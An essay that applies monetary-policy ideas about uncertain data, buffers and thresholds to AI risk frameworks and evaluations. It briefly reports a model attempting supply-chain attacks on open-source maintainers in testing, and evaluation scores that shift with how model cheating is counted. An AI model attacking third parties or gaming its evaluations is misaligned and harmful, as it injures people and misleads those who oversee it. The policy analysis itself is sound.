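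For the same reason, waiting for better data has a greater downside in AI than in monetary policy. In *Monetary Policy Rules with Model and Data Uncertainty*, Ghysels, Swanson and Callan (1998) tested simple rules meant to mimic US interest-rate decisions. With their best rule, waiting nine months for revised monthly data improved precision by about 50%. In nine months, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows almost sixfold, while the usual error in METR's estimates is only about a factor of two.

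### Responding to changes instead of levels

If policymakers can't measure the level of something well, they may be able to respond to how fast it is changing. Orphanides and Williams studied this for two unknown quantities: the natural rate of unemployment, and the natural rate of interest, which is the real interest rate that keeps unemployment at its natural rate. The Taylor rule depends on estimates of both, because it compares current conditions with normal ones. Orphanides and Williams proposed a "difference rule" that needs neither:

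new interest rate = old interest rate + 0.35 × (inflation − target) − 5.96 × (change in unemployment)

Under this rule, the central bank raises the interest rate when inflation is above target or unemployment is falling. It doesn't have to decide what a normal interest rate or unemployment rate would be.

They compared the difference rule with more flexible rules that respond to both levels and changes. The table shows the loss from each rule in their main model of the US economy. The loss combines the variability of inflation, unemployment and interest rates, so lower numbers are better. The baseline error is the error policymakers would make in estimating the natural rates if they used the correct statistical model.

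| Rule | No error | Baseline error | Twice baseline | Three times baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible rule designed for no error | 1.23 | 4.71 | 15.16 | 32.58 |
| Flexible rule designed for baseline error | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| Difference rule | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

Ignoring an error that exists raises the loss from 1.40 to 4.71, much more than the rise from 1.23 to 1.40 that comes from preparing for an error that doesn't exist. Orphanides and Williams concluded that policymakers who are unsure how large their errors are should assume they are larger than their baseline estimate.

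The flexible rule designed for baseline error is already close to a difference rule. Its weight on the level of unemployment is 0.23, down from 1.83 in the rule designed for no error, and its weight on the change in unemployment is 5.39, up from 2.39. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Jonathan Parker objected to ignoring levels altogether. He thought estimates of the natural rates were accurate enough to be useful, and that the best policy would probably weight them according to how noisy they were.

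Responding to changes works only if errors persist. If the errors in two successive readings have the same variance, σ², and a correlation of *c*, the variance of the error in the change between them is

2σ²(1 − *c*)

If the errors in two successive readings each have variance σ² and their correlation is *c*, the error in the change between the readings has variance 2(1 − *c*)σ². This is smaller than σ² only if *c* is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, which is typical of the output gap revisions that Orphanides and van Norden studied, it is a fifth of σ². If the errors are independent, it is twice σ².

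METR's time horizons contain both kinds of error. A mistake that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the trend unchanged, but errors from having few long tasks differ more between models. If METR's usual error of one doubling were independent for each model, the usual error in the difference between two models would be about 1.4 doublings. Two leading models released 3.6 months apart should differ by only about one doubling, so a policy based on that comparison would respond mostly to noise.

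Using more models gives a better estimate. On the same assumption, a line fitted to twelve models released a month apart would show growth of about 0.28 doublings a month, with a standard error of about 0.08. But a growth rule based on this line would respond slowly to a sudden jump. If the newest model came out two doublings above the trend, the estimated doubling time would fall only from 3.6 to 2.8 months, even though the model would be about seven months ahead of the trend.

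A growth rule also doesn't correct a bad starting point. Suppose a company increases its monitoring by 20% each time the longest time horizon doubles. If it begins with half the monitoring it needs, and the need grows at the same rate, it will always have half of what it needs. If progress then stops at a dangerous level, the company will stop adding monitoring while it still has only half of what it needs.

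The difference rule avoids this problem because it also responds to inflation, which central banks can measure fairly well and compare with a target. If the interest rate starts too low, inflation eventually rises and the rule raises the rate. An AI company could use a similar check for common harms, for example by tracking the share of conversations in which a chatbot gives dangerous advice. For rare disasters there may be no such signal until it is too late, so the company still needs an estimate of the level of risk.

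Difference rules can also lead policymakers to overshoot. Janet Yellen joined the FOMC in August 1994, when it was raising interest rates. In her comment on the paper, she recalled that the committee kept looking for signs of a slowdown and seemed ready to continue until it found them, although earlier increases had not yet had their full effect. The Taylor rule, which depends on levels, gave a rate of about 6%, and the increases did end there. Yellen calculated that the difference rule would have raised the rate above 10% by 1996. She admitted that the calculation was a little unfair, because the economy would have responded as rates rose.

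Whether the rule works also depends on how people form expectations. *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1998) found that rules of this type did well in four models of the US economy, while more complicated rules tuned to one model usually did badly in the others. But in a model where people base their expectations on the past, Orphanides and Williams's difference rule had a loss of 5.13. The rule designed on the assumption of no error had a loss of 2.19 without error and 3.54 with twice the baseline error. The difference rule did better only when the error was three times the baseline.

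### When uncertainty calls for a stronger response

Uncertainty about how long a problem will last can justify doing more. The economist Ulf Söderström showed this for a central bank that does not know how persistent inflation is. A simplified example with two periods shows why. A problem of size *x* appears, and policymakers remove an amount *u* of it. What remains is multiplied by *a* in the next period. The total loss, including a cost of acting, is

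(*x* − *u*)² + *a*²(*x* − *u*)² + *u*²

If *A* is the average value of *a*², the best response is

*u* = *x*(1 + *A*) / (2 + *A*)

When policymakers know that *a* is 1, they should remove two thirds of the problem. If *a* is equally likely to be 0 or 2, its average is still 1, but *A* rises from 1 to 2 and they should remove three quarters. The problem may vanish or double, and because losses are squared, the possible doubling matters more than the possible disappearance. The theft of an AI model could create similar uncertainty if the thieves might either fail to use the model or pass it on to many others.

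Robust control means choosing the policy that does best in the worst plausible case, instead of on average. In this example, the worst case is *a* = 2, which makes *A* equal to 4 and the best response five sixths. *Risk Management in Monetary Policy* (Cieslak, Hansen and Pang, 2025) cites work by Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, and by Marc Giannoni, as part of a literature in which policymakers react strongly to possible bad shocks under certain conditions.

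Robust control can also reverse Brainard's advice. His example had an average effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which matches a safeguard whose effect is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The table shows the remaining loss as a share of the loss with no response.

| Response | If the effect is 0.5 | If the effect is 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of full | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Full | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

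A policymaker who wants the best average outcome should choose the 80% response, while one who wants to limit the worst case should choose the full response. The worst case is that the safeguard turns out to be weak and too little of it is in place.

Worst-case planning doesn't always lead to stronger action, because the result depends on which cases the policymaker considers plausible. Suppose the safeguard could backfire, so that its effect is either −0.5 or 1.5. Restricting a model, for example, might drive some users to a competitor with weaker safeguards. Any use of the safeguard would then make the worst case worse than doing nothing, so the robust-control response is zero. The formula for the average case still gives a response of 0.4.

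A stronger response can also make sense if it reduces the chance of a disaster. Suppose an event that would cost 1,000 has a 2% chance of happening, and extra monitoring that costs 5 would reduce that chance to 1%. The monitoring saves 10 on average, so it is worth paying for even though the event probably won't happen either way. Cieslak and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why the Federal Reserve sometimes leans towards higher or lower rates more than its forecasts imply.

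The evidence comes from transcripts of FOMC meetings between 1987 and 2019. A one-standard-deviation increase in the committee's uncertainty about inflation raised the probability of a bias towards tightening by 17 percentage points. Changes in the committee's economic forecasts had an effect of similar size. The committee often signalled that it was ready to act without yet changing the interest rate. An AI company could similarly announce what it will do if the next test confirms a worrying result, and prepare to do so in the meantime.

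### Which assumptions fit AI?

For serious AI risks, the weakest assumption behind certainty equivalence is that errors in either direction do equal harm. Unnecessary monitoring wastes money and delays useful products, but too little could allow an attack or an accident that nobody can undo.

One way to represent this is to measure protection by the time horizon that it suits. Let *d* be the number of doublings by which protection falls short of what a model needs, with a negative *d* for too much protection. Suppose the loss is

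e^*d* − *d* − 1

A shortfall of two doublings then costs about four times as much as an excess of two. If the errors in the best estimate follow a normal distribution with variance *v*, the best level of protection is

*u* = *x̂* + *v*/2

Policymakers should now provide a margin above their best estimate, and the margin grows with the uncertainty.

Suppose a company expects a new model to have a horizon of 8 hours, with a standard error of one doubling, and the published reading is either 4 or 16 hours. The table shows the horizon the company should prepare for in each case.

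| Standard error of the reading | Signal weight | If the reading is 4 hours | If the reading is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 0.50 | 6.7 hours | 13.5 hours |
| 1.7 doublings | 0.25 | 8.7 hours | 12.3 hours |

With the noisier test, the company's response depends less on the reading, as certainty equivalence implies. The margin is also larger, so even after a reading of 4 hours, the company should not reduce its protection below the level for the 8 hours it originally expected. Caution and a strong response are compatible here because caution limits how much protection changes with each new reading, while the lopsided loss raises the average level of protection.

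The size of the margin depends on a loss formula that nobody has measured for AI. If losses from shortfalls grew at twice the rate in the formula, the margin would double. A normal distribution also gives little weight to extreme errors, which might matter most for catastrophic risks. For minor problems, such as a chatbot giving poor but harmless answers, the losses may be close to symmetrical, and the best estimate may be enough without a margin.

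Central banks can also correct mistakes later in a way that isn't possible when harm is irreversible. In *Optimal commitment policy under noisy information*, Aoki (2002) studied a central bank that commits to offsetting errors caused by noisy data. If policy turns out to have been too loose, the bank later makes it slightly too tight. Tighter access rules next month can prevent further misuse of an AI model, but they can't reverse a disaster that has already happened. A company should therefore be quicker to restrict access after a bad result than to widen it after a good one.

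Policy should respond to a worrying but uncertain reading most strongly by increasing the frequency of testing. More frequent testing rarely causes irreversible harm, and it reduces the uncertainty if it uses new tasks. In the formula above, cutting the standard error of the best estimate from one doubling to half a doubling reduces the margin from half a doubling to an eighth of a doubling. The extra tests may therefore offset part of their cost by reducing the need for other precautions.

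## Where should a threshold for action be set?

A company that needs months to put a safeguard in place should set its threshold well below the dangerous level. The gap between the two, or buffer, has to cover how much capability will grow during the delay and the chance that the reading is too low. With METR's latest growth rate, a five-month delay and a moderate allowance for error, the threshold for a time horizon is about a quarter of the dangerous level.

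Thresholds suit all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to publish a model's weights. When a response can vary in degree, policymakers can adjust it gradually as their estimate changes.

### How likely must the danger be?

Let *p* be the probability that a model has passed the dangerous level. Acting when there is no danger (a false alarm) costs *F*, and failing to act when there is danger (a miss) costs *M*. Acting then has an average cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and waiting has an average cost of *pM*, so acting is cheaper when

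*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the company should act once the probability of danger reaches 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1%. Waiting until danger is more likely than not makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

*M*, the cost of a miss, should be the harm the safeguard would have prevented minus the money the company saved by not acting. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of harm. A false alarm costs $1 million and a miss costs a net $9 million, so the company should act once the probability of harm reaches 10%. If the safeguard would prevent only $5 million of harm, a miss costs a net $4 million, so the company needs stronger evidence and should wait until the probability reaches 20%.

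The rule can also be used to infer from a threshold how a company weighs false alarms against misses. A company that acts only when it is 95% sure of a danger is behaving as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a miss. Few companies would defend that ratio for a biological weapon, but their policies seldom contain the numbers needed to check it. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because the policies often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the question of which risks are acceptable among the field's unresolved problems.

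### From a probability to a buffer

Suppose a company decides to act at 10%, and needs five months from measuring a model to having working safeguards. Time horizons double every 3.6 months, and the 95% interval around a reading is a factor of two in each direction. In doublings, the buffer is

buffer = *L*/*D* + *zσ*

where *L* is the delay, *D* is the doubling time, σ is the standard error of the reading and *z* depends on the chosen probability. For 10%, *z* is 1.28. A factor of two is one doubling, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so σ is 1/1.96 = 0.51. This gives

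buffer = 5/3.6 + 1.28 × 0.51 = 1.39 + 0.65 = 2.04 doublings

and the threshold is 2^(−2.04), or 24%, of the dangerous level. If the danger begins at a time horizon of 100 hours, the company should start work when a reading reaches 24 hours. Five months later, the leading models will probably have horizons of about 64 hours, with a 10% chance that they have passed 100.

If the doubling time is seven months, which was METR's first published estimate, the buffer shrinks to 1.37 doublings and the threshold rises to about two fifths of the dangerous level. The table shows the threshold as a share of the dangerous level for three cost ratios.

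| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 38% | 61% |
| 9 times | 24% | 39% |
| 99 times | 17% | 27% |

Even a company that considers the two mistakes equally bad should act at 38% on the faster trend, because of the delay alone. If a company cut the delay from five months to two by preparing safeguards in advance, it could raise the threshold from 24% to 43% and run the same risk.

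Most false alarms under this rule would be early alarms. On the faster trend, the safeguards would be ready on average about 2.4 months before models reached the dangerous level, so the company would pay for protection it didn't yet need. A false alarm would therefore cost less than it would if capability could fall back, which justifies an even lower threshold.

### What the calculation assumes

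The least realistic assumption is that the company knows where the danger begins. If experts can place that point only within a factor of four either way, the combined standard error rises from 0.51 to 1.14 doublings, and the threshold drops from 24% to 14% of the central estimate.

The calculation also assumes that the company measures capability continuously. If it tests every three months, a model can pass the threshold just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. That delay adds as much as 0.83 doublings to the buffer, which also lowers the threshold to about 14%.

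The growth rate is uncertain too. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded even the faster trend. With the other assumptions unchanged, the revision would have lowered the threshold from 41% to 31% of the dangerous level. A company that had set its threshold in November as a fixed number of hours would have had too small a buffer by February.

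Finally, σ covers only random error. It doesn't include mistakes that raise or lower every score, or changes in a model's measured horizon that depend on how the evaluator treats cheating. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but cyber capability did not grow smoothly in 2026.

### When capability jumps

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits (methods of using vulnerabilities to attack), but could not on its own complete an attack on a well-defended target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the model's cyber capability "High", which is below "Critical", the top level on the company's scale.

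AISI later tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks). Zero Energy had stronger security than AISI's earlier range and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

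AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use these models to break into a real company. But a company that considered a 100% success rate dangerous, and cautiously set its threshold at 25%, would have had no warning, because one model scored 0% and the next scored 100%.

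A score of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

A jump like this can happen partly because attacks consist of many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model has the same probability of success at each one.

| Failure rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
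|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 2.5% | 44% |
| 1.25% | 67% |

Halving the failure rate three times turns an attack that almost never works into one that usually does. Real models can retry a failed step or find another route, so the numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows why completed attacks are a poor early warning.

Counting the steps a model completes gives earlier notice than measuring its success rate. AISI did this on its previous range, which had 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished but averaged 16 steps, half of the total, which its success rate of zero did not show.

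Tests with several difficulty levels also show partial progress. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the two OpenAI models on real software and hardware (FrontierCyber) and on complete attack scenarios (CyScenarioBench).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
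| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 14% to 27% were a sign that it had some of the necessary skills, but no one would have predicted from them that the next model would have a perfect record on Zero Energy. The next model did much better on every level except the hardest. Neither model solved anything there, and the newer model's zero is no more reassuring than GPT-5.6 Sol's was.

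A buffer based on average growth can't cover jumps of unknown size, so the company should treat a new model as possibly dangerous until tests of that model suggest otherwise, instead of relying on the previous model's result. OpenAI did something close to this with GPT-6 Astra. Before it had finished testing, it announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level and scaled up its testing of safeguards and security controls. In effect, it acted on a fairly low probability. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI later released the model as its first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

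Organisations that might be attacked also need time to prepare. AISI published its result on 1 December, when GPT-6 Astra was already in use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

### Should a threshold wait for confirmation?

Requiring a second reading before acting reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. Suppose a second test, with new tasks, has an independent error of the same size as the first. Averaging the two results cuts the standard error from 0.51 to 0.36 doublings and shrinks the error part of the buffer by 0.19 doublings, from 0.65 to 0.46. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by that much in about three weeks, so waiting is worthwhile only if the second result arrives sooner. If capability doubles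 every seven months, the company could wait about six weeks.

One well-known trigger in economics requires a sustained change. In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then at the Federal Reserve, proposed that the US government automatically send payments to households at the start of a recession. Her rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. The unemployment rate suits this purpose because it comes out within days of the month's end and is barely revised. In the data she used, the rule had given a signal early in every US recession since 1970.

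Averaging delays the signal only slightly. If unemployment starts rising by 0.1 points a month, the monthly rate is 0.5 points higher after five months and the three-month average after six. For a recession that lasts a year, a one-month delay is reasonable if it means ignoring a single odd reading.

The Sahm rule gave a signal in August 2024. Unemployment was 4.0% in May, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July, an average of 4.13%, up from a low of 3.60% a year earlier. No recession began in the following year. The economy grew at an annual rate of about 3% in the third quarter of 2024, and unemployment was 4.2% in July 2025. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate by half a point in September 2024, which may have helped, but growth was already strong before the cut could have had much effect.

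Sahm had warned that the rule might be overstating the danger of a recession. In past recessions, unemployment rose mainly because employers cut jobs. In 2024, much of the rise came from immigrants and other people entering the labour force faster than employers hired them. The increase was real and sustained, but it was weaker evidence of a recession than it had been in the past. Waiting for more months of data would not have fixed this problem, but data on layoffs and spending helped economists see that the signal was doubtful.

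Confirming a result with a different kind of evidence is more useful than taking another reading of the same indicator. If an AI model scores above a threshold on one set of tasks, a company could check whether the model also does better in the daily work of the company's engineers. The check should be quick, and the company can begin preparing safeguards while it waits for the result.

### Can an unreliable indicator still give good warnings?

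Banking regulators have argued about where to set a threshold for action since the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Under Basel III, the international rules that followed the crisis, national authorities can make banks hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast. Their common guide is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of private debt to GDP and the long-run trend in that ratio. The suggested amount of extra capital is zero when the gap is below 2 percentage points, then rises steadily to 2.5% of banks' risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points.

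The credit gap's trend comes from a version of the Hodrick–Prescott filter, so, like the trends used for the output gap, it is least reliable at the newest date. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl, economists at the Federal Reserve, tested the gap on US data in a 2011 paper. They found that later revisions to the gap were as large as the gap itself, mostly because new observations changed the trend, not because the data were corrected. Acting on a wrong reading could cut lending by a large amount, although they expected interest rates to rise only modestly.

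Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee that writes the Basel rules, replied in a 2014 article. Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis argued that regulators need the gap to warn of crises, and don't need to know what it will look like after revision. Across many countries, the real-time gap had on average been the best single early-warning indicator of banking crises. Earlier BIS work had looked for thresholds that caught at least two thirds of crises with as few false alarms as possible, which implicitly sets a ratio between the harm of a missed crisis and the harm of a false alarm.

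Both findings can be correct, because a figure can be a poor estimate of its final value and still tend to be high before a crisis. The BIS reply is the stronger argument when there is a long record of the events the indicator is supposed to predict. If real-time gaps above 10 points have often preceded crises, regulators can use that threshold without assuming that those real-time figures are accurate.

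AI companies can't make the same argument yet for the worst risks. The BIS researchers had decades of data and dozens of banking crises, while no one has a record of AI catastrophes to check whether a time horizon of 24 hours is a good warning. For those risks, the threshold has to rest on an argument about what the score means, so errors in the score matter more. For common harms such as fraud, companies could use the BIS approach to test which early scores came before a rise in cases. They could also check whether a cheap test predicts success on a harder one, such as Zero Energy.

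### Company thresholds for AI that improves AI

Companies have found it especially hard to define a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, covers this risk under the name "AI Self-improvement". A model reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

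The framework gives the improvement from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. If "several months" means three, OpenAI could produce about three generations before meeting the condition. At five times the 2024 pace, those three months would bring as much progress as 15 months did in 2024. Waiting several months would prevent a false alarm from one lucky breakthrough, but if the acceleration is real, the faster pace makes each month of waiting correspondingly more dangerous.

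*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the condition is also impossible to measure, because OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or the number of months. It proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. This threshold would be clearer, but two months is about 350 working hours, far beyond the 16 hours that METR's older tasks could measure reliably. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. An exact threshold doesn't help much when estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of more than 20.

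OpenAI publishes more immediate measures of its own research. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. This ratio measures how much OpenAI uses AI, and progress could rise by much less than use does. The ratio could still serve as an early warning that prompts closer study, because the company can calculate it every week.

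Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold that allows the company to act sooner. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The normal rate is the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest it has observed over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. Twice that rate means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

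Including expected progress makes a big difference, because an acceleration takes time to detect. Suppose the time horizon's doubling time suddenly fell from 3.6 to 1.8 months, and Anthropic measured one new model a month, each with an independent error of 0.51 doublings. Anthropic would need about six readings before the new growth rate differed from the old one by two standard errors. Those readings would span five months, during which the time horizon would grow about sevenfold.

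Events in 2026 suggest that such delays are a real problem. Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), the company disclosed in a 2 November investor filing that it might imminently meet the threshold, and that it had previously failed to notice the kind of acceleration the threshold covers until afterwards.

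On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, but called that assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the two statements are consistent because the announcement was about where the company's research is heading, while the earlier judgment was about a single model. If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, the decision came about four months late, which is roughly the time the time horizon takes to double. The decision would have come even later if Anthropic had waited for direct evidence from a released model.

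METR's estimate that AI might be doubling Anthropic's pace doesn't establish when the company met the threshold. METR cautioned that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. Press reports such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) compared the pace with that of a year earlier, which isn't the baseline in Anthropic's policy.

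Anthropic's reporting schedule adds to the delay for outsiders. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, with information up to 30 days old, so the latest report can describe models from seven months ago. Its policy requires an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The policy also requires one when an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but the 30-day deadline starts only when the company determines that the risks are significantly greater.

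Under the policy, crossing the threshold calls for better security, closer monitoring of internal AI development and an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, but it does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic commits to delaying development as needed only when it has a clear lead over competitors. An alarm that leads to extra scrutiny can reasonably have a lower threshold than one that stops work, because a false alarm does less harm.

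Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has something closer to an explicit buffer. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards, and sets lower "alert thresholds" for its early-warning tests. An alert should come early enough that a model won't reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. The framework doesn't give a formula for the gap between an alert threshold and a critical level, so outsiders can't check whether the gap is large enough for the current pace of progress. One of the critical levels for AI research also requires progress to have already accelerated substantially, which brings back the problem of late detection.

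### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly avoided basing thresholds on capability scores. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, but the laws use training compute to decide which models to cover. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations.

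Training compute has almost no lag, and in the EU a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Compute is also measured with much less error than a time horizon, and nobody has to wait to see whether a trend persists. However, it is only loosely connected to danger. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024, one of his objections was that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

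A fixed compute threshold also becomes less strict over time. Suppose developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same capability. After two years, the law would still exempt a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations, even though it could do what would originally have taken almost 9 × 10²⁶. The European Commission can correct for this if it keeps the estimate of efficiency up to date, because it can change the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament.

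Compute is better suited to deciding which models to test than to judging which are dangerous. A false alarm means that the developer of a harmless model has to write a safety policy and run some evaluations, which does much less harm than missing a dangerous model. A low threshold is therefore reasonable for requiring tests but not for banning a model, and regulators still need evidence about capability to decide on stronger measures. On this point, the law is vague in much the same way as company policies. SB-53 defines a catastrophe fairly exactly, as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. But it refers only to a "foreseeable and material" risk of one, without stating a probability.

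### Acting before the evidence is firm

People who favour early action argue that firm evidence of the worst risks may come only once the harm has happened. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in a 2025 paper that demanding strong evidence can lead governments to neglect risks that are hard to study, partly because AI companies control much of the information. They recommended rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to test models and document the results. These rules impose little burden if a danger turns out not to exist.

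Some developers now support stronger steps. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. He still considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop AI development, but is convinced that companies need to slow down enough to make it safe (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

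Opponents of early restrictions warn that acting on a false alarm can do harm beyond wasting money. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that drastic measures against speculative risks could make matters worse, for example by concentrating control of AI in a few hands. They preferred policies that make society more resilient whatever happens. OpenAI defended broad access to GPT-5.6 on narrower grounds. Its tests suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so the company argued that withholding it would hurt defenders more than attackers.

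A third objection, from Anthropic's policy, is that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Under the cost-ratio rule, this lowers the benefit of acting alone and therefore raises the probability at which a single company should act. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to a law that covers every major developer, so a government may have good reason to set a lower threshold than any company would choose.

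Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much harm a mistaken decision would do, which depends on the action. Testing, logging and preparing safeguards take few resources and are easy to reverse, so a probability of 1% or 2% may be enough. Delaying a release for a month is a bigger loss, but the company can still release the model later. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so missing a real danger would do much more harm, and the company should have strong evidence of safety first. A permanent ban also needs strong evidence, because the losses from a mistaken ban grow for as long as it lasts.

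A decision to wait should have an expiry date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that they lapse automatically when their assumptions stop holding. The buffer formula can set this date. If the threshold is 24 hours and the longest measured time horizon is 12 hours, capability is one doubling below the threshold. On the current trend, a doubling takes 3.6 months, so the decision should expire after that time. It should expire immediately if the company trains a much stronger model.

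## How should an indicator be revised, published and protected?

An indicator's publisher should keep every old figure, announce release dates in advance, give a reason for each change, and publish ranges with a record of how accurate earlier ranges were. When it replaces a test, it should run the old and new versions on the same AI models. Statistical agencies have learned most of this from their own failures. They have also learned that good methods don't stop people who want a different figure from interfering.

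### Archives, calendars and reasons for change

Agencies used to overwrite old figures when they revised them. Bob Rasche, a former research director at the St. Louis Fed, had trouble finding economic data as agencies had originally released them. In 2006 the bank opened an archive called ALFRED. Whenever the bank updates a series in FRED, its main database, ALFRED keeps the previous version, according to The FRED Blog's *FRASER turns 20* (2024). Researchers can now find in minutes the kind of data that Croushore and Stark spent years collecting.

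The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* gives the example of US employment in September 2017, just after two hurricanes. The first release showed a loss of 33,000 jobs, but later releases showed a gain of as many as 38,000. Someone who looked only at today's figures would not know that policymakers in October 2017 had seen a loss.

An AI archive needs one row for every value ever published. For two of METR's time horizons, it would look like this:

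| Model | Published | 50% horizon, hours | Test version | Reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 | 1.0 | First release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5.3 | 1.1 | New set of tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | March 2026 | 4.9 | 1.1 | Mistake corrected |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14.5 | 1.1 | First release |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 12.0 | 1.1 | Mistake corrected |

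METR already does much of this, and it keeps results from both versions of its test. But its log entry for the March correction is one sentence that doesn't list the old and new values. For incident counts, saving a dated copy of the whole database each month would be enough to build a reporting triangle.

The last column of the table separates routine revisions from method changes. Agencies usually save method changes for planned updates, such as the eight comprehensive updates to US GDP between 1991 and 2023. An AI evaluator could likewise change its tasks once a year on an announced date and correct mistakes as soon as it finds them.

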